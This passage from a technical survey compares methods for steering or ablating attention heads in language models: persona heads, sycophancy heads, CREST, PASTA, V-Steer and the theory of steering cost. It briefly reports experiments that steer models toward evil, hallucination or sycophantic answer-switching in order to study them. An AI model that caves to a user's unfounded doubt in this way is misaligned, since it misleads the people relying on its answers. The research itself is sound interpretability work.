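$$V = \sum_h W_O^h v^h$$

The head contribution score is the dot product of one head's part with the total:

$$s_h = (W_O^h v^h)\cdot V$$

Because the parts add up to $V$, the scores add up to $V \cdot V$, the squared length of the vector. So each score measures how much of the block's persona vector comes from that head. Heads that push in the opposite direction have negative scores.

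Three heads, which Izawa and colleagues named style modulation heads, stood out in each model and were largely the same for all six personas. Hallucination in Qwen was again the exception, with three other heads in layer 19. Steering any one style modulation head strengthened the trait, but the head with the largest effect varied by persona. Finding these heads takes only recorded activations and some arithmetic, which is far less computation than testing every head by steering it.

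Izawa and colleagues then tested whether these heads are necessary for the persona. They gave Qwen a persona in the system prompt and set the outputs of high-scoring heads to zero, first in layer 20 and then in layers 15 and 19. The trait score fell sharply, while removing random heads had no such effect. Coherence and MMLU accuracy held up, so general damage to the model does not explain the drop. But the score fell as they removed heads from three layers, which suggests that the persona does not depend only on the three heads in layer 20.

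### The same persona, steered at five sites

The main test of the argument compares five places to add the persona vector. Two are in the residual stream, just after the attention block and just after the feed-forward block. The others are the attention block's whole output, the three selected heads, and the selected heads together with the heads that push the opposite way. Izawa and colleagues tested each site both by steering toward a trait under a neutral prompt that discouraged it and by steering away from the trait when they had prompted the model to show it. With six personas, this makes 12 conditions per model.

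They scored each site by its trade-off curve, averaging the strongest effect available at each level of coherence from 80 upwards. The selected heads had the highest score in 11 of 12 conditions in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. The size of the lead varied, as these scores for humour show:

| Site | Producing humour in Qwen | Suppressing humour in Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the feed-forward block | 17.8 | 40.7 |
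| Residual stream after the attention block | 29.6 | 94.0 |
| Whole attention output | 28.9 | 89.1 |
| Three selected heads | 60.7 | 100.0 |
| Selected and opposing heads | 41.1 | 88.7 |

The third and fourth rows compare all the heads in one layer with three of them, using the same data and the same direction for each head. The block's persona vector $V$ is the sum of its heads' vectors, each passed through its output matrix, so adding $\alpha V$ to the block's output is the same as adding $\alpha v^h$ to every head in the block. The three heads matched or outperformed the whole block in at least 23 of the 24 conditions. This is cleaner evidence for selection than the comparison in LLaMA-7B, because the layer and the kind of direction stay the same.

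The lower scores in the last row don't show that five heads are too many. That row includes the opposing heads, which Izawa and colleagues had thought might help keep the text coherent. Steering these heads along their own persona vectors adds a push against $V$, which cancels part of the intended effect.

The three exceptions in Llama all involved producing a harmful trait (evil, sycophancy or hallucination). In these cases, steering the residual stream after the attention block scored highest and steering the selected heads came second, with scores of 56.3 and 38.5 for hallucination. All five sites in Llama appear to have been in layer 14, where the selected heads are. Earlier work on persona vectors recommended layer 16 for the residual stream, so the stream may have been at a disadvantage in this model.

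Steering selected heads also gave less favourable benchmark results for harmful traits. When the aim was to suppress a trait or strengthen a harmless one, this method generally did the least damage to MMLU, IFEval and perplexity. When the aim was to strengthen a harmful trait, it still did best on perplexity, but steering the residual stream sometimes lowered MMLU and IFEval scores less. Izawa and colleagues infer that harmful answers involve more than style, and that the parts of the model that produce them overlap with those used for factual reasoning and following instructions. This fits the argument for selecting heads but also limits it, because if a behaviour shares heads with useful abilities, steering those heads will affect both.

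Three heads may also be too few in larger models. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B, Izawa and colleagues found high-scoring heads in several attention layers, and in Gemma the persona vector's direction changed sharply more than once. They suggest that a larger model can spread an ability across more layers. A method that picks one layer and then three heads inside it would miss some of the high-scoring heads.

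### Sycophancy and the comparison with prompting

Sycophancy also seems to be concentrated in a few heads. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied one form of it, in which a model answers correctly, the user replies with something like "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the model switches to a wrong answer. They define the sycophancy rate as the share of correct first answers that become wrong after the challenge.

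Genadi and colleagues' probes could detect sycophancy almost everywhere in Gemma-3-4B, with 99.6% accuracy on the residual stream and 97.3% on the feed-forward blocks. Among the attention heads, the information was concentrated in a small group in the middle layers. These heads paid more attention than others to the user's disagreement and to the model's own apology. The researchers suggest that steering these heads works because they bring the user's doubt into the computation of the second answer.

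They varied both the number of top-ranked heads and the strength of the push. Pushing against the sycophantic direction made the model more likely to keep its correct answers, and pushing along it made the model give way more often. Accuracy on first answers stayed fairly stable. KL divergence grew with the size of the push in either direction. When they intervened on the residual stream or the feed-forward blocks instead, the effect did not change consistently with strength, and the text was often worse.

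At the settings they selected, the sycophancy rates were as follows:

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| System prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random direction in the heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Sycophancy direction in the feed-forward block | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Sycophancy direction in the residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Sycophancy direction in the heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |

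Steering the heads worked best in both models, but the evidence is much stronger for Llama. The published percentages all fit a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of TruthfulQA. If that was its size, steering reduced the reversals in Llama from 44 out of 85 correct answers to 21 out of 84, which is unlikely to be due to chance. In Gemma it reduced them only from 35 out of 86 to 31 out of 90, which could easily be due to chance. About a third of the improvement in Llama also appeared with a random direction, so some of it may come from disturbing the heads in any direction.

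Accuracy after the challenge improved more clearly in Gemma, from 42.6% to 53.6%. Under the same assumption about the test set, that is 18 additional correct second answers. Ten of them were to questions the model first got wrong, so more of the gain came from correcting mistakes than from keeping correct answers.

A system prompt, the obvious alternative to steering, did fairly well. Genadi and colleagues told the model to stay truthful and not to agree blindly with incorrect statements. In Llama, this raised accuracy after the challenge from 37.2% to 48.2%, close to the 49.3% from steering the heads. It also raised accuracy on first answers from 51.8% to 58.5%, whereas steering left it about the same. In Gemma, the prompt raised first-answer accuracy by ten points but didn't change the sycophancy rate, and accuracy after the challenge reached only 48.1%. Steering was clearly better than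 the prompt at reducing reversals, but in Llama it made final answers only slightly more accurate than the prompt did.

The gains carried over unevenly to other questions. In Gemma, steering reduced the sycophancy rate from 52.0% to 44.4% on MMLU, but only from 52.4% to 51.5% on ARC, a set of school science questions. In Llama, the rate fell from 63.9% to 58.8% on MMLU, about the same as with the system prompt, and from 53.4% to 46.7% on ARC.

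Genadi and colleagues also found that steering more feed-forward layers did more harm. They kept α at −10 and steered one, two or four layers of Llama. Accuracy on first answers was 51.8% with one layer, the same as without steering, but fell to 49.4% with two and 41.5% with four. Accuracy after the challenge rose to 41.5% with one layer, then fell to 38.4% with two and 36.0% with four. Some of the text became incoherent or repetitive.

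Each added layer made the total push larger, so this experiment is not clear evidence against broad interventions. A weaker push in four layers might have done no harm. The experiment also concerns feed-forward layers, which Genadi and colleagues had already found hard to steer.

Genadi and colleagues found further evidence that different behaviours use different heads. They repeated the probing for truthfulness and compared the 32 best heads for each behaviour, and only about a third were on both lists. Steering Gemma towards truthfulness made both its first and second answers more accurate, but it still gave way to the user about as often as before.

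### Ranking heads by the words they promote

A head can also be chosen by the words that its output makes more likely, as in *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025). The final matrix of a language model contains one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and a token becomes more probable the more the residual stream points along its vector. A head whose output consists largely of the vectors for "December", "July" and "April" probably helps the model name months. Basile and colleagues found such a head in layer 25 of Mistral-7B, and others for nationalities, politics and numbers.

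One method ranks heads for a concept by how well it can rebuild each head's output from the vectors of a list of related words alone. An algorithm picks the word whose vector best matches the output over many example texts, fits the output as closely as it can with that word, and then picks the next word to match the remainder. After about 50 rounds, the method calculates how much of the variation in the head's output the chosen words explain. The heads with the highest share are the most specialised in the concept.

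They then reverse the sign of the selected heads' outputs, replacing $r^h$ with $-r^h$, which is equivalent to subtracting each head's contribution twice. On TriviaQA, reversing eight heads (0.8% of the total) clearly reduced Mistral-7B's accuracy on questions whose answer is a country. As more heads were reversed, accuracy fell more slowly on other questions than on these. Reversing random heads from the same layers had no significant effect.

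The same procedure reduced toxic text. On one of two sets of prompts designed to provoke it, reversing 8, 16 and 32 heads cut the number of toxic answers to 83%, 68% and 49% of the original. Reversing random heads from the same layers left the number at 95% or above, so general disruption probably doesn't explain most of the fall. On the other set, reversing 32 heads reduced toxic answers barely more than reversing 16.

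Image captions provide the clearest check on quality. In LLaVA-NeXT, a model that describes pictures, reversing 16 heads chosen for colours, sentiments or quantities removed nearly all words for that concept. For example, "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" became "a small dachshund wearing a sweater". The captions kept more than 80% of their original score for similarity to captions written by people. Multiplying the outputs of 32 selected heads by five increased the number of words for the chosen concept by more than 60%.

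These experiments show that intervening on about 1% of the heads can be enough to change what a model writes about. However, Basile and colleagues did not compare this with steering many heads, and their method works only for concepts with a recognisable vocabulary. Random heads also do not always perform so poorly. *ChainSearch* (2026), a study of a synthetic reasoning task, found no consistent advantage in choosing heads by how well they separated contrasting examples.

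Tallini and colleagues, who include four of the five *Head Pursuit* researchers, made the missing comparison in September 2026. They rank heads as *Head Pursuit* does, but steer them with a difference of averages and change each head's output only along directions tied to the chosen words. The method keeps every head that scores more than two standard deviations above the average, which selected 32 to 49 heads, at most 5.1% of a model's total. They tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three tasks: reducing toxicity, turning positive film reviews negative, and reducing sycophancy.

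To compare interventions of similar overall size, they summed the lengths of the vectors in each method and rescaled the strengths so that the totals roughly matched. Intervening on about 40 heads therefore requires a much stronger intervention on each head than intervening on all of them. They then picked the strength that gave the best task result while keeping MMLU accuracy within 1% of the original and no more than doubling perplexity on Wikipedia articles.

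Steering the selected heads worked better than steering every layer of the residual stream in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. In Mistral-7B, for example, the rate of toxic answers was 23.7% without steering, 6.0% with residual-stream steering and 2.0% with steering of selected heads. The exception was sycophancy in Llama-8B, where no method had much effect. Most of the advantage came from selecting the heads rather than from restricting the directions.

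But steering the selected heads also raised perplexity the most in most cases. When it made Mistral-7B's film reviews negative, perplexity rose from 6.8 to 11.6, compared with 6.9 under residual-stream steering. MMLU accuracy barely changed, although that test can miss severe damage to the text a model writes. Tallini and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to harm fluency more than factual knowledge.

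They also steered all heads along the same kind of restricted directions, which allows a comparison of different numbers of heads within one method. In seven of the nine combinations, steering only the selected heads had a stronger effect but led to higher perplexity than steering all heads. It had a stronger effect and led to lower perplexity only for toxicity in Mistral-7B. Li and colleagues had found the same trade-off in LLaMA-7B, where steering all heads had a weaker effect and disturbed the model less. Selection clearly allows a stronger effect, but neither comparison shows that it does less damage when the effect is equal.

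The two earlier head-selection methods did worse in most of these tests. Inference-Time Intervention increased toxicity in two of the three models. Tallini and colleagues think this is because a probe finds heads that detect a property, while only a few heads strongly add it to the residual stream. The three-head method of Izawa and colleagues usually had too little effect, and gave the best result only for toxicity in the DeepSeek model. But the tests ran both methods at strengths their inventors had published for other tasks. On film reviews, the three-head method left perplexity almost unchanged in all three models, so it could probably have been run at a higher strength.

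The results were similar in a DeepSeek model with 67 billion parameters and 6,080 heads. Steering about 3% of the heads worked better than residual-stream steering on all three tasks, but it again raised perplexity more.

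## The case for intervening on many heads

A model can spread one behaviour across many attention heads, so steering only a few may miss much of it. If thirty heads each contribute a little, steering three leaves the other 27 contributions in place, and steering those three more strongly may damage the text before it compensates for the rest. In that case, steering more heads should keep improving results well beyond the first few.

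*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's weights into small interpretable parts without assuming that each part belongs to a single head. In the attention layers, most of the parts span several heads, even for a job as simple as attending to the previous token. This supports the premise that a single job can be spread across several heads, as do Izawa and colleagues' ablations across three layers.

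### Suppressing backtracking in reasoning models

The main evidence comes from CREST, a method Zhang and colleagues built to reduce backtracking and re-checking in reasoning models. Some re-checking helps, but much of it repeats work the model has already done.

To find the heads involved, they ran R1-1.5B, a small reasoning model from DeepSeek, on 500 math problems and split its reasoning into steps at every blank line. They labelled a step "non-linear" if it contained one of ten phrases, such as "Wait", "Alternatively" or "Let me verify", and "linear" otherwise. These labels are crude because a model can re-check a result without using any of these phrases.

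They then fed the finished reasoning back through the model and recorded every head's activation at the end of each step. For each head, they trained a probe to tell the two kinds of step apart, using equal numbers of each. The best probes were more than 85% accurate, while probes trained on randomly chosen tokens did little better than chance. Heads with accurate probes were most common in the deeper layers, but some were in the middle layers.

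A head's steering vector $v^h$ is its average activation over all the non-linear steps. Most of the vectors described so far are differences between two averages, but this one does not subtract the average over the linear steps. It therefore also contains whatever the head outputs at the end of any step, whether or not the model is backtracking.

Zhang and colleagues try to filter out irrelevant parts with a low-rank projection. At each step they add up the activations of all the heads in a layer, and then find the directions along which these sums vary most. If the columns of $Q_n$ are the top $n$ directions, the filtered vector is

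$$\hat v^h = Q_n Q_n^\top v^h$$

The filter keeps only the part of the vector that lies along those directions. All heads in a layer share the same directions so that their vectors remain comparable. The filter removes the parts of the average that lie along directions in which activations hardly vary, but it can't separate backtracking from other things that vary between steps.

At the end of each step, with $v$ scaled to length one, CREST changes the activation $r$ of each selected head to

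$$\hat r = \frac{\|r\|}{\|r-(r\cdot v)\,v\|}\,\bigl(r-(r\cdot v)\,v\bigr)$$

Suppose a head's activation had only two numbers, $r = (3, 4)$, and the backtracking direction was $v = (1, 0)$. Removing the part along $v$ leaves $(0, 4)$, and restoring the original length of 5 gives $(0, 5)$. This rotates the activation away from the backtracking direction without changing its length. Zhang and colleagues chose this rotation partly to avoid tuning a strength for each model, so the number of heads is the only setting left to tune.

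### Three figures for the share of heads

The CREST paper gives three different shares of heads, which belong to different parts of the work.

The 7% figure comes from a preliminary test with a simpler intervention, which subtracts $\alpha v^h$ at the 7% of heads with the most accurate probes. Without steering, R1-1.5B took an average of 22.83 steps to solve each of 100 problems from MATH500, a set of competition problems. Changing α changed the amount of non-linear reasoning. On one problem, the model took 17 steps without steering, 12 when the intervention suppressed non-linear reasoning and 45 when it encouraged it, and answered correctly each time. As a control, Zhang and colleagues applied the same intervention to the 7% of heads with the least accurate probes. The number of steps hardly changed, so the effect depends on which heads are changed. But the control did not measure accuracy,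 and the final method uses a different intervention and a different share of heads.

The 10% figure appears only in the description of how to calibrate CREST, which says to keep the top 10% of heads.

Zhang and colleagues arrived at the 38% figure by steering different shares of the heads in R1-1.5B and the larger R1-7B. They ranked the heads by probe accuracy and tested each share on problems from the 2022 to 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition. In both models, steering about 38% of the heads gave the best balance of accuracy and length, and they made this share the default for their main experiments.

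The main results for mathematics include the following:

| Model and test | Accuracy without and with CREST | Average tokens without and with CREST |
|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B, AIME 2022–24 | 17.8% → 20.0% | 17,034 → 13,388 |
| R1-7B, AIME 2022–24 | 44.4% → 44.4% | 13,709 → 9,488 |
| R1-1.5B, MATH500 | 84.0% → 84.8% | 5,497 → 4,106 |
| R1-7B, MATH500 | 91.6% → 92.4% | 4,020 → 2,661 |
| R1-1.5B, AMC23 | 72.5% → 90.0% | 8,951 → 5,584 |
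| R1-7B, AMC23 | 87.5% → 92.5% | 5,912 → 3,937 |

The paper's headline figures, an accuracy gain of up to 17.5 percentage points and a 37.6% cut in tokens, come from R1-1.5B on AMC23, another set of competition problems. The scores are consistent with a set of 40 problems, which would make the gain seven more correct answers. On the AIME problems used for the sweep, the gain was two problems out of 90 in the smaller model and none in the larger one. The models pick tokens partly at random, so differences of this size could be due to chance. The paper also reports two different results for R1-1.5B on the 2025 AIME, a rise from 20.0% to 30.0% in one table and from 17.0% to 20.3% in another.

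The reductions in length are much more consistent, at 21% to 38% in all six rows. CREST is good evidence that steering more than a third of the heads can shorten reasoning without lowering accuracy, but weaker evidence that it raises accuracy.

Methods that don't steer heads can also shorten reasoning. TIP, one of the comparison methods, makes words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" less likely. With R1-1.5B on the 2022–24 AIME problems, it reached 24.4% accuracy with 14,157 tokens, which was more accurate than CREST but used slightly more tokens. Another method, Dynasor, stops the model early once its answers become consistent. With R1-1.5B on MATH500, it reached 89.0% accuracy with 3,267 tokens, which was more accurate than CREST and used fewer tokens.

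### Getting a model to reason with eight heads

Some interventions on reasoning need far fewer heads. In *COMPASS*, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) told models to answer mathematics problems without showing any working, then steered them towards correct answers. A head's steering direction is its average activation before correct answers minus its average activation before incorrect ones. Dutta and colleagues ranked heads by how much pushing a head's activations along this direction favours the first tokens typical of correct answers. Correct answers often began with "To", as in "To find the total", and incorrect ones often began with a dollar sign.

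They then varied the number of heads in Llama-3.1-8B, keeping α fixed, on GSM8K, a set of school word problems:

| Heads steered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65.0% |
| 1 | 75.1% |
| 2 | 80.4% |
| 4 | 81.9% |
| 8 | 83.7% |

One head provided more than half of the gain. Accuracy was still rising at eight heads, where the sweep stopped, but it probably had little room left to improve. Asking the same model to reason step by step gave 83.4% accuracy.

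These results are compatible with CREST's because the interventions have different aims. Steering in COMPASS makes the model begin a short derivation, and text that begins "To find the total" naturally continues with a calculation. CREST has to suppress a behaviour that can return at any point over thousands of tokens, and it can remove only what the selected heads contribute. Steering one head may be enough to start a behaviour, but removing the behaviour from one head doesn't stop other heads from producing it. Neither paper tests this explanation, but it suggests that the number of heads needed depends on whether the aim is to add or remove a behaviour.

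### Emphasising instructions

PASTA, the 2023 method for directing attention to a marked part of the prompt, comes from a different group, also led by a Zhang. Its experiments show both the benefits and the drawbacks of steering more heads. The group steered each head separately on 1,000 examples from each of four tasks, ranked the heads on each task by the results, and kept those near the top of all four rankings. Depending on the cutoff, this selected 25, 53 or 86 of the 1,024 heads in LLaMA-7B, and 52, 72, 111 or 153 of the 448 heads in GPT-J, an older model.

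In one task, the model reads a short biography and must give the person's occupation in JSON. Without steering, 60.0% of LLaMA-7B's answers were valid JSON, and 54.9% were valid JSON with the right occupation. Steering 53 selected heads raised these scores to 96.6% and 85.1%, but steering all heads did worse than not steering. Zhang and colleagues think that steering all heads amplifies the instruction too much at the expense of the rest of the prompt, which here includes the biography containing the answer.

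Steering more heads made the model follow the instruction more closely, but beyond some point the occupations it gave became less accurate. Fluency fell in the same way when the task was to replace "he" and "she" with "they". Zhang and colleagues recommend steering 50 to 150 heads.

GPT-J shows how much accuracy a model can lose. Steering 153 heads raised the share of its answers in valid JSON from 28.8% to 91.5%, but lowered the share with the right occupation from 25.1% to 18.6%. Among its valid JSON answers, about 87% were right without steering and only about 20% with it. The number of heads may not fully explain the loss, because GPT-J scored 85.7% for format and 79.4% for the right occupation when the researchers chose heads using the JSON task alone.

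For each task and model, they used cross-validation to choose the number of heads:

| Task | LLaMA-7B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in JSON | 53 (5%) | 153 (34%) |
| Changing pronouns | 86 (8%) | 72 (16%) |
| Naming an occupation | 86 (8%) | 111 (25%) |
| Using an updated fact | 86 (8%) | 52 (12%) |

In LLaMA-7B, three of the four tasks did best with the largest number on offer, so still more heads might have done better.

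*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit from extra heads. Its method, V-Steer, is for prompts in which the user's instruction contradicts the system prompt, such as when the system prompt asks for English and the user asks for French. V-Steer finds the heads in which the user's instruction influences the first token of the answer more than the system instruction does. In those heads, it multiplies the stored values of the system instruction by 3.5 and those of the user's instruction by 0.25.

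They compared different selections of heads on four versions of a test with Llama-3.1-8B:

| Heads steered | System instruction followed | Answers that became repetitive |
|---|---|---|
| Selected heads | 79.2–85.6% | 0.02% |
| All heads | 80.6–86.3% | 0.29% |
| A random half | 58.6–69.2% | 0.35% |

Steering all heads raised compliance by 0.4 to 1.4 points and made repetitive answers about 14 times as common, though they were still rare. A random half of the heads did worse than the selected heads on both measures, so steering many heads doesn't make up for choosing them badly. V-Steer can also affect heads that don't qualify, because it changes a stored value shared by four heads even if only one of them qualifies.

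Steering all heads was harmful in PASTA's JSON task but slightly helpful with V-Steer. This is probably because PASTA reduces attention to everything outside the marked text, whereas V-Steer changes only the stored values for the two conflicting instructions.

### A quarter of the heads for obfuscated code

*Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* adapts PASTA to programs deliberately made hard to read, typically by replacing meaningful names with random ones and adding code that does nothing. These changes don't affect a program's output, but they make models worse at predicting it. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on one set of Java programs fell from 76.5% to 64.0%.

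CodeSteer first analyses the program to find the parts that depend on the input and affect the output. It then shifts the model's attention towards those parts while the model writes its answer. It ranks heads by how strongly they already attend to the relevant code when the model produces its first token, and steers roughly the top quarter in each layer it targets. It targets only a band of late layers, so it steers well under a quarter of the model's heads overall.

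The CodeSteer paper explains that the intervention should be strong enough to shift attention but narrow enough not to disrupt unrelated attention patterns. With steering, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the obfuscated programs rose to 77.4%, slightly above its accuracy on the originals. Gains were smaller elsewhere. Obfuscating a second set of programs had lowered DeepSeek-6.7B's accuracy from 79.0% to 66.9%, and steering raised it only to 70.3%. Steering did not help when obfuscation rewrote individual calculations or reversed the conditions of if-statements, perhaps because knowing which lines are relevant doesn't make a confusing line easier to understand.

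The researchers kept the share of heads fixed and reported no results for other shares. Their experiments show that steering a quarter of the heads in some layers can work well, but not that it works better than steering a tenth or all of them.

### Switching off from 1 to 800 heads

The widest sweep ablates heads instead of steering them. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) studied three StarCoder2 code-completion models with 720, 1,152 and 1,920 heads. They sorted each head's attention patterns into groups and trained a classifier to predict from these groups whether the model's next token would be correct. They then calculated how strongly each head's pattern pushed the classifier towards "correct" or "incorrect".

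For each task, the researchers took 1,000 tokens the model had predicted correctly and 1,000 it had predicted incorrectly. They set the outputs of selected heads to zero, from one head up to 800 in models that had that many. The score is the number of wrong predictions this corrected minus the number of correct predictions it made wrong.

Removing a few of the heads with the most influence on the classifier improved the score. The largest model had the best result, a net gain of 271 answers on predicting the end of a line. On filling in text strings, the smallest model had the best gain, 112 answers. Removing heads helped whether their patterns had pointed towards correct or incorrect answers, so a head's value as a signal did not show whether removing it would help.

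The paper's headline improvement of 13.6% comes from the gain of 271 out of 2,000. But the model had originally got half of the test cases wrong. In ordinary use, a model that is right most of the time would have fewer wrong answers to fix, and the intervention could
 change more of its right answers to wrong ones.

When the researchers removed too many influential heads, performance collapsed. Every answer that had been right became wrong, and no wrong answer became right. In the smallest model, performance on filling in text strings collapsed after they removed 200 of the heads that pointed towards correct answers or 100 of those that pointed towards incorrect ones. For predicting the end of a line, the numbers were 400 and 200. Removing random heads, or heads with little influence on the classifier, caused only a gradual decline.

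Katzy and colleagues suggest that a model contains several groups of components that can each produce an answer. Removing a few heads may settle a conflict between these groups, and the collapse may come when removing more heads breaks the last working group. They say this needs more research. If they are right, their explanation supports the idea that models spread abilities over many heads. It doesn't favour broad ablation, though, because the gains came from removing only a small number of heads.

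### Why the best number varies

Most of these experiments found the best results between a handful of heads and all of them. Inference-Time Intervention also fits this pattern, since steering all heads raised its main score less than steering 48. One would expect such a peak even if a behaviour depended mainly on a few heads. Researchers usually add heads in order of rank, so each new head tends to contribute less to the target behaviour, while the total disturbance (and usually the total steering strength) keeps growing. If the ranking is imperfect, some important heads will also be far down the list, and reaching them means steering many unimportant ones. CREST's best share of 38% therefore doesn't show that 38% of the heads take part in backtracking.

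The best number of heads to alter probably depends on how much each alteration harms the model. Zeroing a head removes everything it contributes at every token, and in StarCoder2 this improved results only when few heads were removed. CREST changes one direction in each head and acts only once per reasoning step, so it can alter many more heads before the damage outweighs the benefit. PASTA falls between the two because it leaves a head's values unchanged but redirects most of its attention.

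The best number of heads may also be specific to the task on which researchers tuned it. This is a fair criticism of CREST's AIME results, because Zhang and colleagues chose the 38% share using the same AIME problems. The MATH-500 results may have a milder form of this weakness. According to the paper, the 500 calibration problems came from MATH-500, which has only 500 problems, so the steering vectors may come from the test problems.

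However, CREST also worked, with its settings unchanged, on tasks it was not tuned on. In R1-32B, a larger model that was not part of the sweep, accuracy rose from 56.3% to 59.3% on programming problems, from 32.3% to 40.9% on graduate-level science questions, and from 77.1% to 78.7% on calendar planning. The answers were 12% to 20% shorter. The researchers did not repeat the sweep on these tasks, so intervening on a much smaller or larger share of heads might have done better.

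Zhang and colleagues tuned PASTA more carefully, using separate examples to choose the heads, choose their number and test the result. They also tested heads chosen using only other tasks. On the JSON task, steering these heads raised LLaMA-7B's rate of valid JSON from 60.0% without steering to 88.2%, but lowered its rate of giving the right occupation from 54.9% to 49.1%.

A better test would choose the number of heads on one task and check that choice on another, tuning the intervention strength separately for each number of heads. *ChainSearch* tuned the strength this way on validation problems and tested on 512 others, but all the problems came from the same synthetic task.

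## The case that direction and strength matter more than the number of heads

The third view is that damage depends on how far an intervention moves the model's activations and in which directions, and that the number of heads matters because it affects both. If so, a small change to each of a hundred heads might do no more harm than a large change to each of three. Many of the experiments described so far can't test this because they varied the number of heads without holding the total size of the change fixed.

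### More heads, larger push

Suppose $K$ heads in one layer each add a vector of length $a$ to the residual stream, measured after the output matrix. If $c$ is the average cosine similarity between pairs of these vectors, their sum has length

$$a\sqrt{K + K(K-1)\,c}$$

The total is $Ka$ when all the vectors point the same way ($c = 1$) and $\sqrt{K}\,a$ when they are perpendicular ($c = 0$). Going from 4 to 16 heads at a fixed strength therefore multiplies the total by 4 in the first case and by 2 in the second. If the vectors are loosely aligned, with $c = 0.2$, the total grows from about $2.5a$ to $8a$. There is no exact formula for heads in different layers, because the output of later layers depends on what earlier ones added, but the total usually grows there too.

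Adding heads therefore also increases the total size of the intervention, unless researchers lower the strength to compensate. In COMPASS, Dutta and colleagues kept the strength α fixed as they went from one head to eight, so the rise in accuracy may owe as much to the larger total intervention as to the extra heads. Testing the single best head at a higher strength would help separate the two explanations.

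Tallini and colleagues matched the sum of the vectors' lengths, but this equals the total push only if the vectors point in the same direction. If they are perpendicular to each other and equal in length, 40 heads with a summed length of 1 produce a total push of $1/\sqrt{40}$, or 0.16, while 1,024 heads produce only 0.03. This may partly explain why steering all heads had a weaker effect and usually left perplexity lower in their tests. The calculation is only a rough guide, since their heads were in many layers and they also searched over strengths.

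### What a push costs

A push of a given length can be cheap or expensive depending on its direction. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, and Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, measure the cost by how much the next-token probabilities change. For a small push $\delta$, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately

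$$D \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top G\,\delta$$

The matrix $G$ describes how sensitive the predictions are to a push in each direction. Because $\delta$ appears twice in the approximation, doubling a push roughly quadruples the divergence. Going from 4 to 16 aligned heads at a fixed strength makes the push four times as large and multiplies the divergence by about 16, as long as the pushes stay small enough for the approximation to hold.

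Entesari and colleagues study interventions made just before the final matrix. There, the change in the next-token distribution can be measured as half the variance of the changes in the tokens' scores, with each token weighted by its current probability. Suppose three possible tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Raising the second token's score by 0.5 changes the distribution by about 0.020 nats, and raising the third token's score by the same amount changes it by about 0.011. Raising all three scores by 0.5 doesn't change the distribution, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

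Wang and colleagues computed $G$ at several layers of GPT-2 Small, an early model with a 768-dimensional residual stream. The model's sensitivity fell by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred directions, so the effects of two equally long pushes can differ a millionfold depending on their direction. In the early and middle layers of two 8-billion-parameter models, sensitivity was concentrated in an even smaller share of the directions.

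They then solve for the smallest push, as measured by $G$, that changes a target concept by a given amount. If $q$ is the direction along which the concept's score rises fastest, this push points along $G^{-1}q$. In practice they use a regularised inverse, because $G$ is close to zero in many directions. Ordinary steering ignores $G$ and so treats pushes of the same length as equally large in every direction.

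The same reasoning can be applied to heads. Assume for simplicity that pushes at different heads don't interact. Let a push of size $a_h$ at head $h$ raise the target by $e_h a_h$ at a cost of $\tfrac{1}{2}c_h a_h^2$. For a fixed total effect, the cheapest choice is

$$a_h \propto \frac{e_h}{c_h}$$

Two equally effective heads should share the push equally, which causes half the disruption of steering either one alone. But if the second head is only a tenth as effective and equally disruptive to push, it should get a tenth of the push given to the first, and including it reduces the disruption by just 1%. Pushing both heads equally would cause about 65% more disruption than steering the first alone. On this account, the best number of heads depends on the behaviour. If many heads produce it about equally, it is best to push them all gently, but if it depends on three heads, it is best to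 push only those.

To test their direction, Wang and colleagues steered models towards verb forms such as "runs", "running" or "ran" instead of "run". Once each method had raised the chosen form's share of the probability to the same level, they compared the KL divergence over all the other tokens. In the typical case, Inference-Time Intervention disturbed the other tokens 2.0 times as much as FishBack in GPT-2 Small, 3.1 times as much in Llama-3-8B and 3.6 times as much in Qwen3-8B. Replacing $G$ with a matrix that treats all directions alike raised the disturbance by factors of 1.3, 1.8 and 2.5 respectively, so the choice of direction accounts for much of the gain.

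About three quarters of the way through the two larger models, correcting for $G$ no longer made a significant difference. The test also covers only small grammatical changes to one predicted token. It shows that equally effective interventions can differ in their side effects because of their direction, but it doesn't show that FishBack would keep a long answer coherent.

### Why a stronger push eventually backfires

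As steering gets stronger, the wanted words often become more likely and then less likely. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) explains this with a simplified language model. The model's vocabulary divides into separate concepts, each text belongs to one concept, and it has learned the probabilities perfectly. The steering vector is the average for texts in the target concept minus the average for other texts.

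For each token $z$, let $M(z)$ be its average log-probability after the target texts minus its average log-probability after the other texts. Steering with strength α then changes the token's probability from $p(z)$ to

$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

A token becomes more likely as long as its $M$ is above the average $M$ of the model's current predictions. But steering keeps moving probability towards tokens with a high $M$, which raises that average. The average eventually exceeds the $M$ of most tokens, so their probability peaks and then falls. Only the tokens with the highest $M$ keep becoming more likely.

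For example, suppose the target is joy and only three tokens are possible. "Glad" starts at 10% with $M = 2$, "ecstatic" at 1% with $M = 3$, and "table" at 89% with $M = 0$:

| Strength α | "glad" | "ecstatic" | "table" | Both joy words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 89% | 11% |
| 1 | 40% | 11% | 49% | 51% |
| 2 | 53% | 39% | 9% | 91% |
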